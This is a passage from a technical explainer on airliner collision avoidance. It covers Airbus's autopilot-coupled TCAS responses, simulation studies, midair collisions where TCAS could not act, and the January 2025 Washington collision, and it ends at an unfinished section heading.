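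A 2012 paper for ICAO's Twelfth Air Navigation Conference listed seven states and service providers that had introduced the display. Three of them had switched it off, at Tokyo, Belfast and Cardiff. One reason was that it added another alert to an already crowded screen.

The UK CAA set out its prohibition in 2013. It objected that the data did not adequately distinguish RAs that pilots must report from those they need not, and that controllers might wrongly stop giving instructions. It also saw no assurance that the data would be complete and correct, and no agreed procedures for using them. The Czech display partly addresses the first objection by showing whether the RA is to climb, descend, level off or monitor vertical speed, but the type of RA does not always indicate whether the aircraft will leave its clearance.

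According to Belgocontrol, ICAO's rules allowed for the possibility of a display but contained no procedure for using one. EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide still describes the display as a practice in some countries, not a general requirement. In the United States, FAA procedures continue to rely on the pilot's report. After the Washington collision, the NTSB called for prompt notice after such events, which would help safety analysts but not a controller during an encounter.

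## Letting the autopilot fly the advisory: tests and service experience

Downlinking resolution advisories (RAs) to controllers may help them avoid contradicting the advisories, but it does not address pilots responding late, weakly or not at all. Airbus has addressed this by letting the autopilot fly the RA. In European simulations, this removed more than half of the collision risk that remains with TCAS II, but most of that reduction depended on crews leaving the autopilot on.

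### Flying the manoeuvre by hand

In most airliners, a pilot who receives an RA has to disconnect the autopilot, switch off the flight director (the bars on the main display that show how to pitch and bank), and then bring the vertical speed needle into the green band by hand. Airbus' *Safety First* (2009) calls this an unfamiliar technique that adds to the stress of the alert. According to FlightGlobal, pilots also have to turn to an indicator they rarely use for such precise flying, and they often overreact.

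Paule Botargues, the Airbus engineer who led the project, described the results in a 2008 article for EUROCONTROL's magazine. Many crews reacted late or too strongly, and some flew the wrong way. Sharp manoeuvres injured people in the cabin, and some aircraft overshot their assigned altitudes. The radar data from European airspace, however, suggest that weak responses were much more common than excessive ones.

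### What the coupled system does

TCAS II still selects the manoeuvre. The Airbus function, AP/FD TCAS (for autopilot and flight director), takes the required vertical speed from TCAS II and guides the aircraft to it.

At a traffic advisory (TA), the function arms itself and "TCAS" appears in blue among the autopilot modes on the display. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, the pilot flying then announces "TCAS blue" and checks that the automatic thrust control is on. If "TCAS" does not appear, the pilot instead announces "TCAS, I have control" and prepares to fly by hand.

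If an RA follows, the function engages without any action by the crew:

| Before the RA | What happens at the RA |
|---|---|
| Autopilot and flight director on | The autopilot flies the manoeuvre and the pilots monitor the vertical speed |
| Autopilot off, flight director on | The bars show the manoeuvre and the pilot follows them |
| Both off | The bars reappear and the pilot follows them |

For a climb or descent RA, the autopilot's target vertical speed is 200 feet per minute beyond the required rate, for example 1,700 instead of 1,500. For a "Level off" RA, the target is zero. The aircraft keeps its horizontal course, and the thrust control maintains a safe speed. If the RA only forbids certain vertical speeds, the autopilot holds the current vertical speed but still levels off at the selected altitude.

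When TCAS II strengthens or reverses an RA, the autopilot follows the new target. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* makes this compulsory in its requirements, which are meant to extend the function to other manufacturers' aircraft. At "Clear of conflict", the autopilot heads back towards the selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute, and the pilot adjusts the path to follow the controller's instructions.

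The crew can disconnect the autopilot and flight director at any time and fly the RA manually. Under the SESAR requirements, however, they cannot disable the automatic response in advance while leaving RAs on. They would have to select TA-only mode, which prevents other aircraft's systems from coordinating with an RA that the crew will not follow.

### Preventing the advisory

The companion function, TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP), is meant to reduce the number of RAs by slowing an Airbus's climb or descent as it approaches its selected altitude. An Airbus test pilot told the Flight Safety Foundation that the two simple level-off encounters TCAP was designed for produced more than half of all RAs in Europe.

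The function waits for a TA because the normal way of levelling off is more efficient when no other aircraft is near. In the version that the SESAR Joint Undertaking simulated, the autopilot then reduces the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.15 g and keeps it at or below 1,500 feet per minute for the last 2,000 feet. TCAS II does not change, so it can still issue an RA if the aircraft fails to level off. This avoids the main danger of instead giving TCAS II the altitude selected in the autopilot.

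In one simulated encounter without the function, both aircraft received RAs and passed 1,330 feet apart. With it, neither received an RA and they passed 1,100 feet apart. When a quarter of eligible aircraft had the function, those aircraft received 47 per cent fewer RAs. Equipping every eligible aircraft reduced the risk ratio only from 34.2 to 34.0 per cent, so the function reduces interruptions but has little effect on collision risk.

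The function can cause extra RAs when an aircraft climbs or descends past another, because slowing the climb or descent brings the two closer vertically. In 94 per cent of these cases, the aircraft had already lost their required separation. Having the function account for the other aircraft's altitude solved the problem in simulation, but this would require changing the data that TCAS II sends to the autopilot.

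### Which aircraft have the two functions

The European Aviation Safety Agency certified the coupled autopilot on the A380 in August 2009, as Airbus' *EASA certifies new "Autopilot/Flight Director" TCAS mode for A380* (2009) announced. Both functions have since become standard on new Airbus airliners:

| Aircraft | Autopilot flies the RA | Softer approach to the assigned altitude |
|---|---|---|
| A350 | All | All |
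| A380 | All | Delivered since July 2013 |
| A330 | Built since April 2012 | Built since October 2017, or February 2016 with Rolls-Royce engines |
| A320 family | Built since February 2017 | Built since early 2021 |

Most aircraft in the fleet are older ones. According to the SKYbrary article *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, 33 per cent of A330s and 31 per cent of the A320 family had the coupled function enabled in September 2021. The A340 cannot have it. There are now standards that any manufacturer can use, but the article, last revised in June 2022, lists only Airbus aircraft.

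### Simulated collision risk

The most detailed evidence comes from the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study that used a European encounter model and assumed that 20 per cent of pilots flying by hand ignore their RAs. The researchers then gave every aircraft with TCAS II a coupled autopilot and assumed either that those pilots disconnected it and still ignored the RA, or that they let it follow the RA.

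With pilots responding by hand as they typically do, the risk ratio was 33.2 per cent. With automatic responses at 0.25 g, it was as follows:

| Autopilot's reaction time | Crews refuse as often as before | No crew refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 s | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 s | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 s | 38.6% | 22.9% |

With a four-second reaction, flying the RAs more accurately lowers the ratio by only about 2 percentage points. Persuading the remaining crews to let the autopilot act lowers it by another 18 points. A slow autopilot can be worse than a pilot because it responds with the same delay when TCAS II strengthens or reverses an RA, while a pilot is supposed to react faster to those changes.

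The small gain from accuracy is surprising, since ACASA's earlier study found that accurate flying greatly reduced a pilot's risk. The difference probably arises because SESAR based its model pilots on recordings from around 2005. Weak responses were more common in the later radar data, so an accurate autopilot may help more than this table suggests.

Coupling does not make controllers' plans and RAs agree more often. In the simulations, aircraft moved against the controller's plan more often with coupling, because more of them followed their RAs. In one example, two aircraft passed 1,000 feet apart when one crew ignored its RA, and 850 feet apart when both aircraft followed theirs. The researchers accepted this as a consequence of better compliance.

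Researchers also tested whether a faster response would allow TCAS II to wait longer before issuing a resolution advisory (RA). With RAs three seconds later and an autopilot that reacted in two seconds, 7 per cent fewer aircraft received an RA, and the collision risk was still about 60 per cent lower than with manual flying. But waiting was occasionally dangerous. In one encounter, the delay changed an order to descend into an order to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, which reduced the gap between the aircraft from 1,200 feet to 50.

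Airbus had already commissioned a similar study from the consultancy Egis Avia. Airbus published the results in *FAST 45* (2009), so these are the manufacturer's figures. The function more than halved an equipped aircraft's collision risk. Installing it on 7 per cent of aircraft benefited European airspace as much as giving every aircraft version 7.1 of the TCAS II software. Egis Avia also helped to prepare the SESAR report, and Airbus reviewed and approved it, so the two studies are not independent.

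### Pilot trials and service data

Airbus demonstrated the coupled system to Air France, British Airways, KLM, Lufthansa, Northwest, SAS and United. In her 2008 article, Botargues reported that all seven considered it simple and a fundamental safety improvement. These were opinions given to the manufacturer, not measurements of how well the pilots flew.

In its own trials, Airbus found that pilots could misread the display when the needle sat exactly on the edge of the green band. The 200-foot margin puts the needle clearly inside the band. Earlier descriptions of the design gave a margin of 100 feet.

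The only figure from service also comes from Airbus, which analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s. Crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of RAs. Even if every crew that disconnected it then ignored the RA, the refusal rate would be 9 per cent, less than half of SESAR's overall assumption. But SESAR assumed only 10 per cent above about 5,000 feet, where these long-haul aircraft spend most of their time. The sample may also be small, at about 140 RAs if the flights averaged eight hours and RAs occurred at the rate measured in European airspace. The figure also does not show how accurately the autopilot flew the RAs.

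### Objections to automatic responses

An autopilot will follow a false RA as readily as a genuine one. The rules already require pilots to do the same, so coupling the autopilot to the system changes nothing when the pilot would have complied anyway. It does, however, remove the accidental protection provided by pilots who do not respond. A crew with good reason to doubt an RA, such as a controller's warning about false alerts in the area, would have to disconnect the autopilot in time.

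Pilots may also lose the skill of flying an RA by hand, which they still need if the function fails or is not installed. Airbus recommends training in both methods and says training guidelines call for practice at least once every three years. That is infrequent for a manoeuvre pilots may otherwise not fly for years. However, the European radar data suggest that the skill is already weak.

Retrofit cost is harder to judge. Some older aircraft need new flight computers or other equipment, but Airbus reports that many A320s and A330s already have the equipment and only need the function activated. Equipment costs therefore cannot fully explain why so few use it. The function also protects an aircraft even if no other aircraft has it, so an airline does not have to wait for others to adopt it, unlike with the collision avoidance systems of the 1960s.

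The hardest case is a pilot who has just accepted a controller's instruction that contradicts the RA. Airbus developed the function partly because such conflicts led crews to react wrongly, according to ATC Network's *Egis Avia assessed the safety performance of a new function onboard AIRBUS*. In manual flight the pilot must act to follow an RA, but with the autopilot on, the aircraft follows it unless the pilot intervenes. SESAR's researchers therefore considered it conservative to assume that pilots would refuse RAs as often as before.

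This advantage disappears if the pilot has already taken control, as the 747's captain had near Yaizu and the Tupolev's commander had over Überlingen. In both cockpits, the Airbus function would have shown the pilot how to climb but would not have flown the climb. It would have been more likely to help near Bern, where the business jet's crew were already following their RA when the controller contradicted it. A coupled autopilot would have kept climbing unless the crew disconnected it or selected another mode. The 91 per cent figure does not separate out RAs that contradicted a controller, so it does not show how often crews would override the autopilot in such a conflict.

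### Comparison with automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has a system that can take control from a pilot who is flying by hand, which the Airbus function never does. This automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the Air Force began to install on F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. It works even when the autopilot is off, so it can save a pilot who has lost consciousness.

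An automatic takeover is easier to justify for avoiding terrain than for avoiding other aircraft. Terrain does not move, and pulling up is nearly always correct, so the system can wait until the last moment, when a false alarm is unlikely. Airliners have to begin avoiding each other much earlier, while either aircraft may still level off or turn, so a system that took control at every RA would override pilots in many encounters that would have ended safely anyway.

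## Collisions in which the system was absent or could not act

An autopilot can fly a resolution advisory (RA) only if TCAS II issues one, and that depends largely on what equipment the other aircraft carries. Five collisions between 1996 and 2019 each exposed a different gap in the equipment, and no crew received an RA in any of them.

### What the other aircraft has to carry

The FAA's guidance for operators includes a table of the protection a crew can expect, which the NTSB reproduces in its report on the Washington collision:

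| Other aircraft | Own aircraft has TCAS I, or TCAS II in TA-only mode | Own aircraft has TCAS II or ACAS Xa in normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| No working transponder | No protection | No protection |
| No transponder, but broadcasts ADS-B Out on 1090 MHz | Traffic advisory (TA), with ACAS Xa only | TA, with ACAS Xa only |
| Transponder that does not report altitude | TA, but nothing above 15,500 ft | TA, but nothing above 15,500 ft |
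| Transponder that reports altitude | TA | TA and RA |
| TCAS I, or TCAS II in TA-only mode | TA | TA and RA |
| TCAS II or ACAS Xa in normal mode | TA | TA and coordinated RA |

TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. If such an aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B Out, ACAS Xa can warn of it but will not order a manoeuvre, because it cannot check the broadcast position by interrogation. These warnings will bring no benefit until airlines start flying with ACAS Xa.

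Without an altitude report from the other aircraft, the system cannot determine whether a climb or a descent would help, so it can only alert the crew to look. With an altitude report, it can issue an RA, but the other crew may be unaware of the danger and could manoeuvre in any direction. If the other aircraft has TCAS I, or TCAS II in TA-only mode, its crew also gets a warning but no order. The systems coordinate their orders only when both aircraft have TCAS II or ACAS Xa in normal mode. All of this assumes that the crew's own equipment, including the transponder, is working.

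### Neither aircraft equipped: Charkhi Dadri, 1996

On 12 November 1996, a Saudi Arabian Airlines Boeing 747 leaving Delhi collided with an Ilyushin Il-76 arriving from Kazakhstan. All 349 people on the two aircraft died. It is still the world's deadliest midair collision, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Tragic beyond words*.

The aircraft were flying towards each other on the same route. The controller had assigned 14,000 feet to the 747 and 15,000 feet to the Il-76, but the Il-76 descended to 14,000. The official inquiry, *Report of Court of Inquiry on Mid-Air Collision* (Lahoti, 1997), named this unauthorised descent as the root cause.

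The Il-76's radio operator spoke to the controller but had no clear view of the instruments. He reported reaching 15,000 feet 77 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft was still at about 16,400. Delhi's radar did not show altitudes, so the controller relied on the crew's altitude reports. The controller then told them about the 747 ahead at 14,000 feet, and the inquiry concluded that most of the crew mistook this for a clearance to descend to that level.

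Eighteen seconds before the collision, the commander asked which level they had been given. The radio operator told him to keep to 15,000 feet, and four seconds before impact urged him to climb back to it. Both aircraft had been in cloud for about half a minute, and the recorders show no avoiding action by either crew.

Neither aircraft had a collision avoidance system. If both had carried TCAS II with its current settings, the crews would have received a TA about 45 seconds before the collision and an RA about 30 seconds before. The aircraft were closing at 1,300 feet per second, so they would still have been more than six nautical miles apart at the RA. The RA would have come 12 seconds before the commander's question.

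If only the 747 had carried TCAS II, its crew could probably have avoided the collision, provided the Il-76's transponder reported its altitude. The standard response to the system's advice moves a level aircraft about 590 feet vertically in 30 seconds, and TCAS II aims for a gap of 400 feet at the altitude of the collision.

By the time the inquiry reported, India had decided to require collision avoidance systems from January 1999, and Lahoti asked ICAO to consider making them compulsory worldwide. He considered a simpler device that the Il-76 also lacked at least as important: an alert that sounds when an aircraft departs from its selected altitude. He thought the alert would have greatly improved the chances of avoiding the collision, provided the crew had understood the clearance and selected the right altitude.

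The inquiry did not count the lack of altitude-reporting radar as a contributing factor, because no rule required Delhi to have it. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility but a poor guide to preventing collisions, since equipment that was not required might still have saved everyone on board.

### Military aircraft outside the requirement: off Namibia, 1997

The 1990s rules covered civil operators, although military transports often used the same airspace. On 13 September 1997, a US Air Force C-141 and a German Air Force Tupolev Tu-154 collided at 35,000 feet, about 65 nautical miles off the coast of Namibia, killing all 33 people on the two aircraft. Neither aircraft had TCAS, according to Aviation Week's *TCAS Needed On Military And Cargo Transports*.

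The German crew had filed a flight plan for 39,000 feet but were still at 35,000, the level assigned to the C-141. Controllers at Windhoek were in contact with the C-141 but had received no flight plan for the Tupolev. Controllers at Luanda had plans for both aircraft, and the American investigation criticised them for not finding a way to warn the C-141.

With TCAS II on both aircraft, the crews could have expected a TA about 48 seconds before the collision and an RA about 35 seconds before. Aviation Safety Network quotes the president of the American investigation board, who did not consider the absence of TCAS a cause or a substantial contributing factor, but thought that a working system could have prevented the accident. These opinions are compatible because TCAS II can prevent a collision when a crew is flying at the wrong level, even though it does not prevent that error.

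The accident's effect on military policy is less clear. Albright (2012), in *Case Study C-141 65-9405 & Luftwaffe 74*, recalls working on the Air Force's budget in 1994, when a senior general refused to pay for TCAS because pilots could use their eyes. He writes that the money came after the collision. But the military had already decided in early 1997 to put TCAS on its KC-135 tankers, and Sherman (2000), in *Safer Flying in the Military*, credits two crashes in 1996 with speeding up the wider programme. The collision probably added urgency to work that had already begun.

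By 2000 the American military had committed to fitting at least 1,500 aircraft, mainly transports and tankers, with TCAS and terrain warning systems. Bunko (2002) reported in *C-5 fleet safer with anti-collision upgrade* that the last operational C-5 transport received TCAS in October 2002.

### A transponder on standby: Brazil, 2006

A Gol Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet, both carrying TCAS, collided over the Amazon on 29 September 2006. They were flying head-on at 37,000 feet when the Legacy's left winglet struck the 737's left wing. All 154 people on the 737 died, while the damaged Legacy landed safely, according to AIN's *NTSB, Cenipa at Odds over Midair Accident Report* (2008).

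The jet's transponder had gone into standby, which disabled the jet's own TCAS and hid the jet from the 737's. The transponder did not transmit again until three minutes after the collision. Code7700's *Case Study EMB-135BJ N600XL & GOL 1907* confirms that neither crew received an alert.

If the transponder had been working, both crews could have expected a TA about 48 seconds before the collision and an RA about 35 seconds before. The standard response would have moved either aircraft about 710 feet in those 35 seconds, so one crew's response should have been enough to prevent the collision.

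Cenipa, Brazil's accident investigation agency, blamed the pilots and air traffic control. AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008) reports that both of the jet's pilots were absorbed in fuel calculations when the transponder went into standby, and that Cenipa concluded they failed to notice because they had divided their tasks poorly. The NTSB accepted the facts but disputed some conclusions. It found no evidence that the pilots had broken any regulations and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, thought Cenipa had not sufficiently analysed air traffic control's failings.

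A warning that the pilots could not overlook might have helped here, because they could then have tried to restore the transponder. Requiring more aircraft to carry TCAS would not have helped. Some of the airline flights in Michalski and Drozdowski's European radar data still had no TCAS in operation.

### A wrong altitude: Senegal, 2015

In September 2015 an air ambulance and a Boeing 737 collided over Senegal, and all seven people in the air ambulance died. The air ambulance had been reporting the wrong altitude.

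Such an error can make a real threat look harmless. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at 35,000 feet, but one reports 34,000. The other aircraft's TCAS II calculates a height difference of 1,000 feet. At that altitude, it issues an RA between level aircraft only if the calculated difference is less than 700 feet, so the crew gets no warning, however close the two aircraft come. The controller's screen also shows them 1,000 feet apart.

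Installing TCAS II on the aircraft with the faulty altitude as well would probably not solve the problem, because the second unit would compare its own aircraft's wrong altitude with the other's correct one and calculate the same 1,000-foot gap. The remedy is to detect the error by maintaining and checking altimeters or by comparing reported altitudes with an independent measurement.

### A display without an alert: Ketchikan, 2019

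Six people died in May 2019 when two sightseeing floatplanes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska. Both aircraft had traffic displays, but neither pilot received an alert.

A display without alerts helps only a pilot who looks at it at the right moment, and a pilot flying by eye has good reason to be looking outside. The NTSB describes a type of ADS-B receiver that avoids this problem by announcing aloud the other aircraft's clock position, distance and relative height, and whether it is climbing or descending. The pilot can then look straight towards the traffic, whereas a pilot who hears the TCAS alert "Traffic, traffic" has to check the display first to find out where to look. These receivers are designed for light aircraft in visual conditions and do not recommend manoeuvres, so the pilot still has to see the other aircraft and decide how to avoid it.

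### What the death toll can show

The five collisions killed 549 people, nearly eight times as many as died at Überlingen, where one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS II. Gaps in equipment therefore account for far more of the deaths described here than conflicts between controllers and TCAS II do.

However, 382 of the 549 deaths were in the Charkhi Dadri and Namibia collisions, which happened before the worldwide requirement took effect. The other three collisions killed 167 people, a little over twice the toll at Überlingen. The totals also depend heavily on how many people were on board, and these accidents are examples of different gaps, not a complete count.

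These collisions also do not measure how well TCAS II works. When an RA prevents a collision, the event may leave only an incident report, or no public record at all. Collisions should therefore be concentrated among aircraft that the system cannot protect, even if those aircraft make up a small part of the traffic. To estimate the system's benefit, researchers would need more than accident records. They would also need to know how often equipped and unequipped aircraft came into conflict, including all the conflicts that ended safely.

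### Who should have to carry what

A working transponder that reports the correct altitude is the most valuable equipment another aircraft can carry for an airliner's safety. In Espindle and colleagues' simulations of American traffic, TCAS II on one aircraft removed about seven-eighths of the collision risk even when the other aircraft did not have it. The transponder therefore allows most of the possible risk reduction, and it costs far less than a second TCAS II installation. But it does not help when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system.

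The case for extending the full requirement was strongest for large cargo aircraft, which fly in the same airspace as airliners and can carry the same equipment. The FAA later explained that Congress had left them out in 1987 because there were few of them, they flew mostly at night, and they did not seem to pose a significant risk to passenger aircraft. The risk to cargo crews counted for little in this reasoning, which became weaker as the overnight cargo business grew. The NTSB saw no reason to treat large cargo aircraft and airliners differently.

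Cargo airlines proposed ADS-B as an alternative. At a congressional hearing in February 1997, the NTSB's vice chairman, Robert Francis, called it "enormously optimistic" to expect collision avoidance from ADS-B in the near future, and he wanted cargo aircraft to have the proven system first (U.S. House of Representatives, *Proposal to Require Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems on Cargo Aircraft*, 1997). Nearly thirty years later, ADS-B receivers still do not give pilots manoeuvre instructions, which supports his view.

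The objections to TCAS II are stronger for small aircraft. The equipment adds weight and cost, and each unit adds interrogations to crowded radio frequencies. Many small piston aircraft also cannot sustain the climb of 1,500 feet per minute that an RA usually requires. At the time of the hearing, American rules required only TCAS I on passenger aircraft with 10 to 30 seats, and neither system on smaller ones. A receiver with spoken alerts is a more proportionate requirement for sightseeing flights, but it depends on position broadcasts, so it works well only if every aircraft in the area has ADS-B Out.

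Military operators object to TCAS for practical reasons as well as the need for secrecy. The US Navy needed a month per aircraft to install TCAS and terrain warnings together. Formations also need special equipment, because aircraft that fly close together on purpose would otherwise trigger alerts. Sherman describes a military version of TCAS that allows for this, but its makers designed it for transports and tankers, not for combat aircraft.

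Secrecy is a good reason for some aircraft not to broadcast their positions, and American rules let the FAA exempt sensitive government missions from transmitting ADS-B Out. It is a weaker reason to switch off the transponder in busy civil airspace, because a transponder can answer interrogations with the aircraft's altitude without broadcasting its position, as the Army helicopter's did at Washington in 2025. Those answers are enough for an airliner's TCAS II to issue an RA if the airliner is high enough.

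## The Washington collision of January 2025: investigation, simulations and aftermath

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet arriving from Wichita, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The jet's TCAS II gave its crew a traffic advisory (TA) 19 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory (RA), which would have told them to manoeuvre, because TCAS II is designed to withhold RAs near the ground. The helicopter had a transponder that reported its altitude, so the jet's crew could have received an RA if they had been about 450 feet higher.

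### A helicopter route under the approach

Helicopters crossing Washington followed published routes along the rivers. Route 4 ran down the eastern bank of the Potomac past the airport, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Aircraft landing on runway 33 crossed it just before touchdown. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would be about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal three-degree glidepath. The route had no lateral boundary, and the gap was smaller further out over the river.

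The FAA had not designed the routes to separate helicopters from aeroplanes, but it did not explain this on its chart. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed assumed they would be clear of airliners if they stayed at or below the route altitude. Airline pilots had even less information, because their approach charts did not show the helicopter routes.

Many helicopters also flew too high. In 13 months of radar data, 260 of the 523 flights along that part of Route 4 exceeded its altitude limit at some point. Altimeter errors were one likely reason, because several small errors in a barometric altimeter, each within tolerance, can add up. Investigators found a discrepancy of about 100 feet on three similar Black Hawks and concluded that the accident crew's altimeter had probably read about 100 feet too low. The collision happened at about 278 feet, so the altimeter would have shown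 roughly 180 feet, which is within the limit.

### Visual separation at night

The helicopter's pilot was flying her annual evaluation with night vision goggles, while an instructor beside her handled the radio. The jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which would leave more room for departures. Only 5 to 7 per cent of aircraft arriving from the south landed on runway 33.

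The same controller was working both the aeroplane and helicopter positions. Each position had its own frequency, so both crews could hear the controller but not each other.

| Time | Jet | Helicopter | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:43:39 | Crew acknowledges the change to runway 33 | | Clears the jet to land there |
| 20:46:02 | | Instructor reports the jet in sight and asks for visual separation | Points out the jet, then approves the request |
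| 20:47:33 | | | Conflict alert begins |
| 20:47:39–40 | "Traffic, traffic" | | Asks whether the helicopter has the jet in sight |
| 20:47:42 | | A pilot briefly presses the transmit switch | Tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet |
| 20:47:44 | | Instructor again reports the jet in sight and asks for visual separation | Approves |
| 20:47:53 | Wings level on final approach | Instructor asks the pilot to move left | |
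| 20:47:58 | Pilot pulls up sharply | | |
| 20:47:59 | Collision | Collision | |

The helicopter's crew missed two important parts of the controller's messages. In the first message, he described the jet as "circling" to runway 33, but poor reception cut out that word. Hearing it might have alerted the crew that the jet would leave the line of aircraft approaching runway 1 and cross their route. In the second, he told them to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction.

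When the instructor first reported the jet in sight, it was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark. Investigators who watched similar traffic through night vision goggles struggled to tell which aircraft was closest. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out another aircraft. His request to move left, six seconds before the collision, fits this explanation. Moving left would have taken the helicopter away from traffic for runway 1, but the jet was already on the left, where he could not have seen it through his goggles if he was looking straight ahead.

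The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, and he gave neither crew a safety alert. His conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, but controllers at the tower were used to hearing it. Over the previous half-hour, it could be heard in the background of 18 controller transmissions. The alert also looked and sounded the same whether a conflict was minor or severe.

### The probable cause

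The NTSB listed the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB also found that the air traffic system relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving.

The NTSB named three other causes:

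- The helicopter's crew did not apply visual separation effectively.
- The tower team lost track of the situation under the high workload of the combined positions, and had no process for assessing such risks as they arose.
- The Army had not made its pilots aware of the permitted errors in their altimeters.

The limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft were a contributing factor. The others were an unsustainable rate of arrivals at the airport, weak safety management at the Army and the FAA, poor sharing of data, and the FAA's failure to adopt earlier recommendations, including one for ADS-B In. The limits of the alerting systems reasonably rank below the route and the use of visual separation, since they did not bring the two aircraft together. But effective alerts could still have saved everyone aboard after the other safeguards had failed.

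### What the equipment did

The TA sounded when the jet was 448 feet above the surface and about one nautical mile from the helicopter. TCAS II also silences spoken TAs below 400 feet in a descent. If the conflict had developed about six seconds later, the crew would have had only a yellow "TRAFFIC" caution on their displays.

TCAS withholds resolution advisories (RAs) below 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. According to the NTSB, the limits date from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger RAs in aircraft coming in to land. Mode S transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could filter out many of these alerts, but nobody revised the limits. The jet had version 7.0 of the software, the same version as the aircraft at Überlingen, but version 7.1 would have performed no differently here.

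The jet's pilots could not manoeuvre on a TA alone, and they did not mention this one to each other. If the first officer had checked the display, he would probably have seen a symbol showing the helicopter one mile ahead and 200 feet below. Even then he might not have found the helicopter outside, because for the next nine seconds its lights were lost among the city's. Only one of five PSA pilots investigators asked knew the height below which the system withholds RAs, so a crew might also have waited for an RA that the system would not issue.

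The controller's transmissions may have reassured the jet's crew. In the seconds around the TA, they could hear him ask the helicopter whether it had the jet in sight, tell it to pass behind, and approve visual separation. A PSA captain told investigators that in this situation he would look for the traffic but continue to trust the controller. The accident crew never discussed these transmissions, so investigators could not establish whether the pilots had noticed them. If they had, the controller's words may have made the warning seem less urgent without contradicting it, which would be a milder form of the problem at Überlingen.

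The helicopter had no TCAS and no built-in traffic display. Its transponder answered interrogations, but incorrect settings prevented it from broadcasting ADS-B Out. Seven other Black Hawks in the battalion had also stopped broadcasting because of an incorrect setting. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive the signal.

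The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could show traffic. Investigators calculated that the tablet software could have issued an alert 48 seconds before the collision, giving the jet's direction, distance and relative height. But pilots usually strapped the tablets to their thighs and did not watch them while flying low along these routes. Their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio, and the cabin was too noisy to hear it otherwise. The software also silences spoken alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only nine feet above that height.

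### What other equipment might have done

Investigators simulated the alerts each crew would have received with different equipment. The jet's simulated ADS-B In alerts did not depend on the helicopter broadcasting its position, because ground stations can broadcast the radar positions of aircraft that do not broadcast their own.

| Seconds before the collision | Alert | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
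| 59 | ADS-B In tells the jet's crew of traffic ahead, low, three miles away and descending | Simulated |
| 48 | Tablet alert in the helicopter | Possible, but inaudible |
| 35 | ADS-B In tells the jet's crew of traffic ahead, low and two miles away | Simulated |
| About 27 | TA from ACAS Xa in the jet | Simulated |
| 26 | Controller's conflict alert | Yes |
| 19 | TA from TCAS II in the jet | Yes |

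None of these alerts includes a manoeuvre. To find out what an RA might have achieved, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with six combinations of equipment. Two used TCAS II, one with its present limits and one with RAs allowed down to 300 feet. Three used ACAS Xa, one with its present limits and the others with RAs allowed down to 400 and 300 feet. In the sixth, the helicopter carried a draft version of ACAS Xr and the jet carried TCAS II version 7.1.

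Researchers ran each combination at least 100 times with different errors in the tracking data. They took the aircraft's positions either from radar, which updated every 4.7 seconds, or from a more accurate reconstruction with a position every second. The simulated pilots ignored TAs but followed every RA, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The researchers then estimated the risk of a near midair collision.

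| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near midair collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II in the jet, with RAs down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, with RAs down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr in the helicopter, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa currently has the same height limits as TCAS II, so installing it would have given the jet's crew an earlier warning but still no RA.

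A rough calculation suggests that even a late RA could have prevented the collision. If TCAS II had ordered a climb at the 15-second threshold that applies just above 1,000 feet, the jet's crew would have had about ten seconds left after a five-second reaction. With the standard acceleration and rate of climb, the jet would have passed roughly 250 feet above the collision point.

However, the exact limit matters because the jet descended through 400 feet about 13 seconds before the collision. A limit of 400 feet would have left only about two seconds for an RA based on that threshold.

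ACAS Xr has a similar weakness. Under the draft standard, it stops alerting below 200 feet, the maximum altitude of Route 4, so a helicopter that kept to the limit would have been flying at or below the height where alerts stop. Lincoln Laboratory expected a much larger benefit if the system kept alerting down to 100 feet.

These results cover variations of a single encounter and assume that pilots follow RAs perfectly, which European radar data show is far from typical. The simulations also could not show how many unneeded RAs a lower limit would cause. Airline crews near Washington already received 111 TAs a month because of helicopters, and with lower limits some of these encounters would also produce RAs. An RA shortly before landing could force the crew to abandon the approach, which would add to a busy tower's workload. The NTSB therefore had good reason to ask the FAA to study lower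 limits before requiring them.

### Whether the crew could have used a better warning

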